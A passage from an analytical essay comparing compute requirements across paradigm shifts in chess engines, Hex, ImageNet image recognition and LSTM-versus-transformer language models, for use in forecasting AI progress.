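In 2020, Stockfish's developers combined the two approaches by replacing the handcrafted evaluation with a small neural network, NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), while keeping alpha-beta search. Because a chess move changes only a few squares, the program can update the network's previous calculation instead of repeating all of it. This makes the network fast enough to evaluate the many positions an alpha-beta search visits on an ordinary processor. The network learned from evaluations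 by an earlier version of Stockfish that used human chess knowledge. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls Stockfish 17, which uses this design, the strongest chess engine of its day.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) built a chess model that plays without search. They took 10 million human games, had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in them, and trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. The model saw about 3.2 × 10^12 tokens, so its training took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. To choose a move, it scores each legal move separately and plays the one with the highest score, which takes about 10^12 FLOP when there are about 30 legal moves.

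The transformer reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions that the model might fail to win, and that programs take fuller advantage of its occasional blunders. People and programs also rarely play each other, so the two ratings may not be comparable.

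This training run depended on the older paradigm, because the transformer would have had nothing to learn from without a strong program to copy. Stockfish spent about 8,900 days of processor time scoring the moves. This is about 3 × 10^18 clock cycles, less than a thousandth of the training compute. The paper also expresses doubt that more scale alone would let the transformer match Stockfish.

The same approach can take much less compute with a design suited to chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that transformers from the Leela Chess Zero team outperform theirs at a similar size and need fewer FLOP. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the Leela team's own account, notes that Ruoss and colleagues wanted to imitate a search program, not to play as well as possible. One of Leela's later networks, BT4, processes the board in a single pass and outputs a probability for every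 move, which takes on the order of 10^10 FLOP. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4 plays at grandmaster level this way. Its training data came from self-play games that used tree search, so it still relied on search during training.

### Trading training for search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with up to 10^17 FLOP for the largest board. On small boards, another program can play perfectly, which gave Jones a fixed standard for comparison.

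Over most of the range, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 rating points, so a model with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar scaling in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. Within this paradigm, a forecaster could have calculated a compute requirement from experiments that used much less compute.

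Jones then varied the amount of search per move and found that ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much compute during play. This falls within the range that *GATE* assumes for AI in general, where ten times as much training compute is worth 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. The exchange has limits, since a program must evaluate at least one position, and any particular network's performance levels off as it searches more.

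Which of two equally strong programs uses less total compute depends on how many moves they will play. Suppose one takes 10^17 FLOP to train and 10^8 per move, and the other takes 10^16 to train and 1.5 × 10^9 per move. The second uses less in total until each has made about 64 million moves.

### The requirement under different counts

The table below collects these figures. Most of the compute figures are estimates that could be wrong by a factor of several, and those for Deep Blue and Stockfish are in general operations or clock cycles instead of FLOP. The ratings marked "tournament" come from one competition that Ruoss and colleagues ran, so they can be compared with each other but not with Kasparov's rating. The Hex entry uses the estimate from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) of about 4 million FLOP per position for one of Jones's networks.

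| Program and setting | Training FLOP | FLOP or operations per move | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 3 minutes | Very little | 10^15 | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |
| Stockfish 8, slowed down | Very little | 10^9 to 10^10 | About 2,850, Kasparov's level |
| Stockfish 8, 1 minute | Very little | 10^13 | No wins in 100 games against AlphaZero |
| AlphaZero, 1 minute | 10^22 | 10^16 | 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish 8 |
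| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 10^22 | 10^12 | 2,470 (tournament) |
| AlphaZero, policy only, no search | 10^22 | 3 × 10^9 | 1,777 (tournament) |
| Transformer of 2024, no search | 5 × 10^21 | 10^12 | 2,299 (tournament) |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds | Unknown | 10^10 to 10^11 | 2,935 (tournament) |
| AlphaZero in Go after 8 hours, 1 second | 10^22 | 3 × 10^14 | Passed the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
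| KataGo in Go, 1,600 simulations | 1 to 2 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^13 | Above ELF OpenGo |
| Hex program, 9 × 9 board, 64 simulations | Up to 10^17 | 3 × 10^8 | About equal to perfect play |

The shift to self-play raised the training compute needed for top-level chess from almost nothing to about 10^22 FLOP. Improvements to the old paradigm had already cut the compute per move needed to play like Kasparov by a factor of 100,000 or more compared with Deep Blue. Neither figure describes a general effect of changing methods. Even with the same training compute, the three AlphaZero entries for chess range from 1,777 points without search to a level that Stockfish 8 couldn't beat.

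The comparison between AlphaZero and the 2024 transformer also depends on whether we measure training compute or compute per move. They use about the same compute per move when AlphaZero is limited to 400 simulations, and the transformer took about half as much compute to train. But the transformer is also 171 points weaker, so this doesn't show that it would take less compute to train to equal strength. Stockfish 16 beats both with perhaps a tenth to a hundredth of their arithmetic per move.

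The total compute for training and play depends on how many games a system plays. AlphaZero's chess training took about as much compute as 10 million of Deep Blue's moves, enough for some 250,000 games. For a single match against a world champion, Deep Blue's approach needed far less compute in total. In Go, this alternative wasn't available, because search-only programs weren't close to professional level. A forecaster in 1997 who expected champion-level Go to come from a bigger Deep Blue would have counted the compute for search and left out the 10^22 FLOP of training.

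## Image recognition before and after deep learning

The old chess programs needed almost no training, so they had little training compute to compare with that of their successors. Image recognition allows a closer comparison because researchers trained both old and new systems on the same photographs.

The ImageNet contest began in 2010. The organisers gave each team about 1.2 million photographs labelled with 1,000 categories, then tested the teams' systems on new photographs. Each system had five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, the lowest error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, AlexNet, a deep network from the University of Toronto, got 16.4%, while the runner-up got 26.2%. Most teams had switched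 to deep networks by the following year. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a winning error rate of 3.57% in 2015, compared with about 5% for a trained person. In 2017 the winning rate was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

### Handcrafted features and a linear classifier

The winning systems of 2010 and 2011 processed a photograph in four steps:

1. They divided it into thousands of small overlapping patches and described each patch with formulas that people had designed, such as a count of the edges running in each direction.
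2. They encoded each description by comparing it with a stored set of typical patches.
3. They combined the codes into one long list of numbers, called a signature, for the whole photograph.
4. For each category, a linear classifier multiplied every number in the signature by a weight and added up the results. The categories with the highest totals became the guesses.

In earlier systems, only the last step learned from the labels. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the whole image in many successive layers. Training adjusted all 60 million of its parameters together, so it learned its own features from the pixels.

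### Training compute on both sides of the shift

The teams that used handcrafted features reported computing time, not FLOP, so we have to convert their figures to compare them. A processor core of the time could perform at most about eight FLOP per clock cycle, or 1.6 × 10^10 per second at 2 GHz. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which estimates the compute behind well-known AI systems, assumes that programs achieve 17% of the peak speed of ordinary processors. That gives about 2.7 × 10^9 FLOP per second for each core.

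*Large-scale Image Classification* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2011) describes the system that won in 2010, which combined six sets of features. Computing one set took 2 to 15 seconds per photograph on one core, so computing all six for 1.2 million photographs took between 1.4 × 10^7 and 1.1 × 10^8 core-seconds, or 4 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP. The team then trained the classifiers within a week on 12 eight-core machines, which adds at most 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting the classifiers' arithmetic directly gives a lower figure, about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, probably because the machines spent much of the week reading terabytes of data. Training the whole system therefore took roughly 1 to 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

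A year later, the old method needed much less compute. *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification* (Sánchez and Perronnin) describes the Xerox laboratory's system that won the 2011 contest. Training took three and a half days for each of two sets of features, on one machine with eight cores. This is about 4.8 × 10^6 core-seconds in total, or 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP if the processors ran at about 2 GHz.

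OpenAI estimates that training AlexNet took just under 5 × 10^17 FLOP. It multiplies 1.2 million photographs by 90 passes, 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per photograph, two operations per step, and a factor of three to include the work of adjusting the network. A separate estimate, based on the five to six days AlexNet trained on two gaming graphics cards, gives almost the same total.

All three teams also reported results on the 2010 photographs, which makes their accuracy comparable:

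| System | Top-5 accuracy, 2010 photographs | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2010 contest | 71.8% | 1 to 5 × 10^17 |
| Sánchez and Perronnin | 74.3% | About 10^16 |
| AlexNet | 83.0% | 5 × 10^17 |

The figures for the first two systems could be several times too high or too low. Even so, AlexNet clearly didn't win by needing far less training compute than its predecessors. It used at least as much as the 2010 winner and perhaps 40 times as much as Sánchez and Perronnin's system.

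After training, AlexNet needed less compute than the 2010 winner to classify a photograph. One pass through the network takes about 1.5 × 10^9 FLOP, while the 2010 winner's six sets of features took 3 × 10^10 or more. Averaging AlexNet's predictions over ten crops of the photograph, a common way to improve accuracy, would still have used only half as much. In chess, self-play programs used more compute than Stockfish both in training and per move, so a shift to learned features doesn't always affect compute the same way.

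### Could the old method have matched AlexNet?

Sánchez and Perronnin's system used about a fortieth as much compute as AlexNet, so it is unclear how well the older method would have done with the same amount. Their experiments suggest that it was still improving. Making the signature 16 times as long raised accuracy from 32.7% to 46.2%, and a further eightfold increase raised it to 56.1%. They then sampled ten times as many patches, doubled the signature's length and trained for four times as many steps, which raised accuracy to 67.9%. Adding a second set of features, based on colour, raised it to 74.3%.

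To match AlexNet's 83.0% accuracy, the error had to fall by another third, from 25.7% to 17.0%. The colour features had cut it by a fifth for twice the compute. Two more doublings would have been enough if they had worked equally well, but new features tend to repeat what the old ones already capture. The 2010 winners' contest slides, *ImageNet classification* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2010), put their best single method at about 65% and all six feature sets together at 71.8%. Combining the sets also cut the error by about a fifth, but took roughly six times the compute. At that rate, matching AlexNet would have taken about 30 times as much compute as Sánchez and Perronnin used, or 4 × 10^17 FLOP, which is slightly less than AlexNet used.

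Other results suggest that the old method was levelling off. A refined version later reached 73.1% with signatures only a sixteenth as long, so the extra length was adding little by then. Sánchez and Perronnin found that ten times as many training steps improved accuracy by only one or two percentage points. In the 2012 contest, the three best entries after AlexNet had error rates of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%, no better than the previous year's winner. The photographs had changed slightly, though, and none of those teams is known to have used 30 times as much compute.

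More FLOP might not have helped without faster access to data. When Sánchez and Perronnin trained on uncompressed image signatures, the machine spent so long reading them that it could keep only one of its 16 processing units busy. Their main contribution was a way to compress the signatures.

The published results don't show whether the old method could have matched AlexNet, and a forecaster in 2011 could have defended either answer. On the optimistic extrapolation, the old method would have needed about as much compute as AlexNet, but signs that its performance was levelling off suggest that it might never have matched AlexNet at all.

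### Forty-four times less compute by 2019

The measurements are much better for the period after 2012, because researchers could retrain the networks. Hernandez and Brown used published code to train more than a dozen designs with mostly standard settings. They recorded how many passes through the training photographs each design needed to match AlexNet. They calculated the total computation by multiplying the number of passes by the number of photographs and the computation per photograph.

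The table gives results for some of these networks. Hernandez and Brown counted a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends counting it as two, so Hernandez and Brown's totals are doubled here to match the figures above.

| Network | Year | Passes needed | FLOP to match AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 5.3 × 10^17 |
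| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.4 × 10^17 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 2.4 × 10^17 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 4.8 × 10^16 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 2.6 × 10^16 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 1.2 × 10^16 |

EfficientNet needed 1/22 as many passes as AlexNet and half as much computation per pass, which accounts for the 44-fold reduction in computation. The computation required halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times as efficient.

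GoogLeNet, which left out many of the connections in a dense network, accounts for a factor of 4.3 in the saving. Hernandez and Brown attribute the rest to several other changes, including batch normalization (a technique similar to layer normalization) and shortcuts that carry information past some of the layers. They tested few of these separately and warn that the gains may not simply multiply.

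The compute savings Hernandez and Brown measured depend partly on choices such as the training schedule. In the standard schedule, the program makes large adjustments at first and suddenly switches to smaller ones after 30 passes through the training data. Many networks matched AlexNet's accuracy only on the next pass. When Hernandez and Brown made the change gradual, the savings often grew by a factor of two to four, although final accuracy barely changed.

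They also counted only the final training run. EfficientNet's designers used a program to search for a good design, and the total excludes that search. OpenAI estimates that an earlier search, for a different network, took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times AlexNet's training compute. Developers can reuse a design, so it makes sense to leave out the search when estimating how much compute the next user will need, but not when estimating how much it took to make the advance.

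The 44-fold saving is measured from AlexNet, so it leaves out any gain from the move to deep networks. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge this and don't estimate how much compute earlier systems would have needed to match AlexNet. By the previous calculation, those systems might have needed about as much as AlexNet used, or no amount might have been enough. Cotra assumed slower progress than this study found but based her discount mainly on it, and a rate measured after one breakthrough can't show how much compute the next will save.

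The later efficiency gains also changed which paradigm was better with little compute. EfficientNet matched AlexNet's accuracy using about as much compute as Sánchez and Perronnin's less accurate system. In 2012, that much compute would have been enough for only two of AlexNet's 90 passes through the training data. A smaller network might have used it better, but anyone comparing the two approaches at 10^16 FLOP that year could easily have preferred handcrafted features.

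### Why a later study found faster progress

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the requirement halves every nine months instead of every 16. They didn't retrain anything. They collected the accuracy, compute and amount of training data reported for 124 image models, then fitted a formula to all of them. In the formula, accuracy depends partly on data and partly on this quantity:

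effective compute = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(compute)

Because the logarithm is natural, waiting a year has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. With these coefficients, the requirement halves in about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on many random samples of their data and got an average of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months is well inside that range, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A nine-month halving time means methods become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. The threefold yearly gain in Alexander's 2026 retrospective, which covered AI more broadly, is much closer to this figure than to the older estimate.

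One of the two reasons Erdil and Besiroglu give for the difference is that Hernandez and Brown retrained the old networks with modern software. This seems unlikely to explain much, because a faster software library doesn't change how many operations a network needs. Faster software could matter for models whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu had to estimate from training time.

Their other reason is that matching AlexNet is an easy target. They used threshold-based estimates to show how the halving time changes with the accuracy required, this time counting only a system's first guess:

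| Accuracy required (first guess) | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

An old network can reach an easy target with a modest amount of extra compute, so a better design saves little. If the target is hard, the old network may need enormous compute or never reach it, so the measured saving can be almost any size. This is the tenfold difference that Alexander cited in defence of Cotra's estimate.

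However, almost all of that difference comes from the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, and found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as for AlexNet. At the rate for 88%, the requirement would fall about 250,000-fold in a year. That figure is not a sound basis for extrapolation, but a capability that no system has yet reached lies at this difficult end of the scale, where the measured rate is least stable.

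Whether a new design saves compute can depend on the accuracy target. VGG-11 needed 40% more compute than AlexNet to match AlexNet's accuracy, but in Hernandez and Brown's tests it reached 86.8%, while AlexNet stopped at about 79%.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The image-recognition networks Hernandez and Brown tested were all convolutional. In the early 2020s, many researchers turned to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. A convolutional network starts by combining neighbouring pixels, whereas a vision transformer can relate any patch to any other from the first layer and has to learn which relations matter.

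Vision transformers don't help at every scale. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy revisited a 1989 convolutional network that read handwritten digits. Adding modern techniques cut its error by more than half without extra compute or data. But a miniature vision transformer with the same compute as the 1989 network performed poorly. Someone who tested the two designs only at that scale would have rejected the transformer.

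With far more compute and data, convolutional networks and vision transformers perform about equally well. In Erdil and Besiroglu's data, BiT-L, a very large convolutional network, reduced the first-guess error by 24.2 percentage points compared with AlexNet, and ViT-H/14, a leading vision transformer, reduced it by 24.8. A later transformer, ViT-e, reduced it by 27.6, but their study doesn't pair it with a convolutional network of similar size. These results don't give a compute-equivalent gain, since the networks didn't all use the same compute.

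Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month figure can't show whether the arrival of transformers changed the rate of progress. Their formula assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate and that all models from the same year benefit equally, whatever their design. They chose a constant rate because they had too little data to estimate a separate one for each year, and they warn against concluding that progress was constant. If vision transformers had suddenly halved the compute requirement, the formula would have spread the saving over the whole decade.

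## Recurrent networks, transformers and savings that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained language models of many sizes on the same text, using both transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. The transformers' advantage grew with compute, so the amount of compute transformers save depends on how good the model has to be. Nobody trained handcrafted image systems and deep networks over the same wide range of compute to see how the gap between them changed.

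### How the two designs process text

A recurrent network reads text one token at a time, using each token to update a list of numbers called the "hidden state". Everything it retains about the earlier text has to fit in that state. An LSTM adds learned gates that control how much of the memory to keep, overwrite and pass on. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a chip can't compute the steps in parallel.

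In a transformer, each token can draw directly on any earlier one. The network computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. During training the whole text is available, so a chip can do this for every position at once. When the model generates text, it still produces one token at a time.

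*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, compared the number of operations in recurrent and attention layers. For a text of n tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, a recurrent layer takes on the order of n × d² operations and an attention layer n² × d. For a sentence of 50 tokens with d = 512, that is about 13 million operations for the recurrent layer and 1.3 million for the attention layer. The attention layer takes more operations than the recurrent layer once the text has more than d tokens.

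The hidden state seems to limit LSTMs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a study from OpenAI, found that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but did worse on later ones.

### Translation in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation from English into German and French. The BLEU scores below measure overlap with human translations. An ensemble combines the outputs of several trained models.

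| System | German score | German training FLOP | French score | French training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (recurrent) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
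| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

On German translation, the base transformer beat a single GNMT model with a seventh of the compute and the GNMT ensemble with about a fifty-fifth. On French, the base transformer did worse than the older systems, and only the big version beat them, using about a forty-eighth of the GNMT ensemble's compute. The two ensemble ratios are close to the factor of 61 that Hernandez and Brown calculated, but ensembles use compute inefficiently, so comparing against them overstates the transformer's advantage.

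The FLOP figures also partly measure time. The base model's 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP is the product of eight chips, 12 hours of running time and 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second, which is about each chip's top speed. Recurrent networks tend to leave chips waiting, and this method counts the waiting time as computation, so it overstates how much arithmetic they do.

### Taking a modern transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain a much larger gain in efficiency, which they put at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They based this figure on Ho and colleagues' finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months over that period, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Ho and colleagues had fitted a formula to more than 200 published results on two standard collections of text.

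To find where such a gain could have come from, Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, experiments that reverse one improvement at a time. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant reached. A newer activation function, the simple nonlinear step inside each layer, reduced that compute by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The choice of optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters, accounted for a factor of 1.67, and normalizing the numbers before each layer's main computation instead of after it accounted for 1.87. Different schedules for the size of the adjustments made less than a 5% difference.

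The savings from separate components don't multiply. When the team reversed four components together to make a "retro" transformer resembling the 2017 original, multiplying the separate results gave a predicted 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. They suggest that an old component does worse in a modern model than in an old one, just as a Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a 2.7-fold loss. By either method, several years of refinements to the transformer improved efficiency by much less than a factor of ten at this scale.

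### Why the gap grows

The comparison with LSTMs showed much larger savings. At a loss of 5.3, the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. At a lower loss the ratio was 29, and extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives about 77. By 2023, all the changes in the study together give a 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave 6,930, and much of the commentary, including Epoch AI's and Forethought's, still uses that version's figures.

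The growth follows from the slopes of the two scaling laws. Suppose the old method's removable loss is aC^(−α) and the new method's is bC^(−β). If the old method uses C FLOP, the new one needs the amount C′ that gives the same loss:

b × C′^(−β) = a × C^(−α)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's curve is steeper (β greater than α), the gain grows with C for as long as both curves hold.

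Gundlach and colleagues' fit for LSTMs has a = 39.7 and α = 0.067. The curve for modern transformers, given earlier, has b = 86.2 and β = 0.093. The gain is therefore about 0.00024 × C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

| LSTM compute (FLOP) | Loss reached | Transformer compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 5.3 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 |
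| 10^18 | 4.4 | 4 × 10^16 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 3.7 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 94 |
| 10^22 | 3.2 | 3 × 10^19 | 340 |
| 10^24 | 2.9 | 8 × 10^20 | 1,200 |

As in chess, the savings depend on which system's compute we hold fixed. A transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP using 340 times less compute. But an LSTM would need about 3,300 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP, which is roughly the 2023 frontier on the trend that the team uses. This second figure is close to the published total of 3,360.

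The formula also gives a gain of 1 at about 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would be better. That scale is far outside the range of the fit, but the result is similar to that of the miniature vision transformer, which performed poorly with 1989 levels of compute.

### The change from Kaplan to Chinchilla

A saving can grow with scale even if the network design stays the same. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al.) also advised developers to put most of any increase in compute into a larger model rather than more text. DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that developers should increase both in equal proportion. It then tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as its earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on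 a wide range of tests.

The Kaplan rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens for a budget of 10^23 FLOP. A common version of the Chinchilla rule, which uses 20 tokens per parameter, gives about 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens for the same budget.

Gundlach and colleagues worked out how much extra compute the older Kaplan rule requires. They assumed that DeepMind's formula for loss is correct, calculated the loss a developer would get by following that rule with a given compute budget, and then found the smallest budget that could reach the same loss. Their formula gives almost no saving at 10^19 FLOP, but savings of about 3-fold at 10^22, 7-fold at 10^23 and 18-fold at 10^24.

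According to later studies that they cite, Kaplan's team went wrong partly because its models were small and it left some parameters out of the count. In the range where the team ran its experiments, though, the two rules give nearly the same result. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the correction took two years because the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. A forecaster in 2020 who extrapolated from Kaplan's rule would have overestimated the compute requirement by a factor that grew with model size, even though the paradigm had not changed.

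### One series of models, two rates of progress

If the gain from an algorithm depends on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same method but more compute each year. The measured gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but the gain over dense transformers, which run the whole network on every token, stays at a factor of 2, so progress relative to dense transformers is zero.

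The 63% in this example comes entirely from using more compute on an existing method. Adding it to the growth in compute as an independent source of improvement would wrongly imply that it would continue if compute stopped growing.

The studies that Forethought cites suggest that mixture-of-experts saves more compute at larger scales. If so, progress relative to dense transformers would also be above zero, but the two reference algorithms would still give different rates.

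Forethought calculated how much of the measured progress would remain if compute had not grown. On the first version's figures, the efficiency gain over LSTMs between 2017 and 2025 is 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did, but 155-fold if it stays at 10^18 FLOP. At constant compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the original switch to transformers, so progress at constant compute was much slower still after that switch.

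### Could an LSTM have matched GPT-2?

By Yudkowsky's reckoning, a steady discount implies that a design from before the transformer could match GPT-2 with about twice its compute. Nobody has trained such a model, but the fitted curves give an estimate of the compute it would need. According to figures quoted by Byrnes, GPT-2 was trained on 32 of Google's chips for a week, which is on the order of 10^21 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' curve for the retro transformer, the closest to GPT-2's design, implies that an LSTM would need about 600 times as much to match it. If the difference between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, the factor would be roughly 200 or 1,600. GPT-2 probably used its compute less efficiently than the models behind the curve, which would lower these factors somewhat.

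Even the smallest measured gap, 7.9 at the scale where LSTMs do best, is well above 2. Yudkowsky was right that the test would fail, and the steady discount underestimated the saving by a factor of hundreds. But the old method would still have needed only a finite amount of compute. At 600 times GPT-2's compute, the LSTM would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. The run might be impractically slow, because an LSTM must process each text in order, but the estimate for the old paradigm would have held as an upper bound on the compute required.

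The transformer accounts for almost the whole failure. If it counted among the methods of early 2017, as it might under Cotra's rule, those methods would have passed or nearly passed the test, because the retro transformer needs only 1.33 to 2.7 times as much compute as a modern one. The discount works badly over periods that include an invention like this, but well otherwise.

Once the transformer existed, measuring its advantage took little compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, a model that Nvidia released in 2017. A forecaster with that equipment could have found the difference in slope soon after the transformer appeared, but no experiment on LSTMs alone would have revealed it.

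### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. Epoch AI notes that the first version measured LSTMs only below 10^17 FLOP and extended the results to 10^23. The LSTM curve has to extend even further, because an LSTM would need more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10^22. That is over eight orders of magnitude beyond the measured range. If LSTMs level off before that point, the true gain is larger than 3,360-fold or undefined.

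Small errors in slope also matter a lot over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. When they held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the coefficients fixed instead, which also changes the losses within the measured range, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the explanation for the progress is more reliable than the estimate of its size.

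The LSTMs may also have had too little tuning. The team began with settings that other researchers had recommended in 2017, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. One LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. On the team's LSTM curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times the compute, which matches the gap between LSTMs and transformers at a loss of 5.3. Other such settings may remain undiscovered, because most researchers stopped working on large LSTMs after 2017. The LSTMs also learned from only 32 tokens at a time, which limited how well they could learn to use earlier text. On the other hand, the passages were only 128 tokens long, and longer ones would widen the gap if LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens.

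Gundlach and colleagues cite other comparisons of slopes, which disagree with each other. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers also had the steeper curve in speech models, but Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference in how several designs, including an LSTM-transformer hybrid, improved with more data.

Newer recurrent networks have caught up with transformers. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared dense transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM whose main layers can process a training text in parallel. They trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP each. xLSTM reached a lower loss at every compute budget. Its compute grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the compute for attention grows with the square of the length. Developers can therefore train a larger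 xLSTM model with the same compute, and this advantage increases with longer texts.

Some of the team work for NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, and the study measured only loss, not performance on tasks, and didn't test mixture-of-experts models. But its compute range is much closer to that of real language models than Gundlach and colleagues' range is. The study doesn't change the result of the GPT-2 test, which excludes techniques from after 2017, but it suggests that recurrence itself didn't cause the large gap. The gap was specific to the LSTM as people built it in 2017, and seven or eight more years of work on recurrent networks removed it. A compute requirement attributed to a whole paradigm may describe only the version that existed when researchers moved on.

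### How quickly do language model methods improve?

Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from almost nothing to 60-fold. They are based on different reference algorithms, measures of performance and amounts of compute.

Byrnes thinks the eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact of scale dependence. He divides progress since the transformer into five kinds. Improvements to the core learning algorithm have reduced the compute needed by perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. Methods for handling longer texts matter too, but he can't put a number on them. Better use of particular chips saves money without reducing FLOP, and these savings are limited because utilization can't exceed 100%. The other two are better data and new kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, that he doesn't think can be expressed as efficiency.

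Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of chips and 8 from better data. The better algorithms and data would then have reduced the FLOP requirement about 40-fold in seven years. He chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

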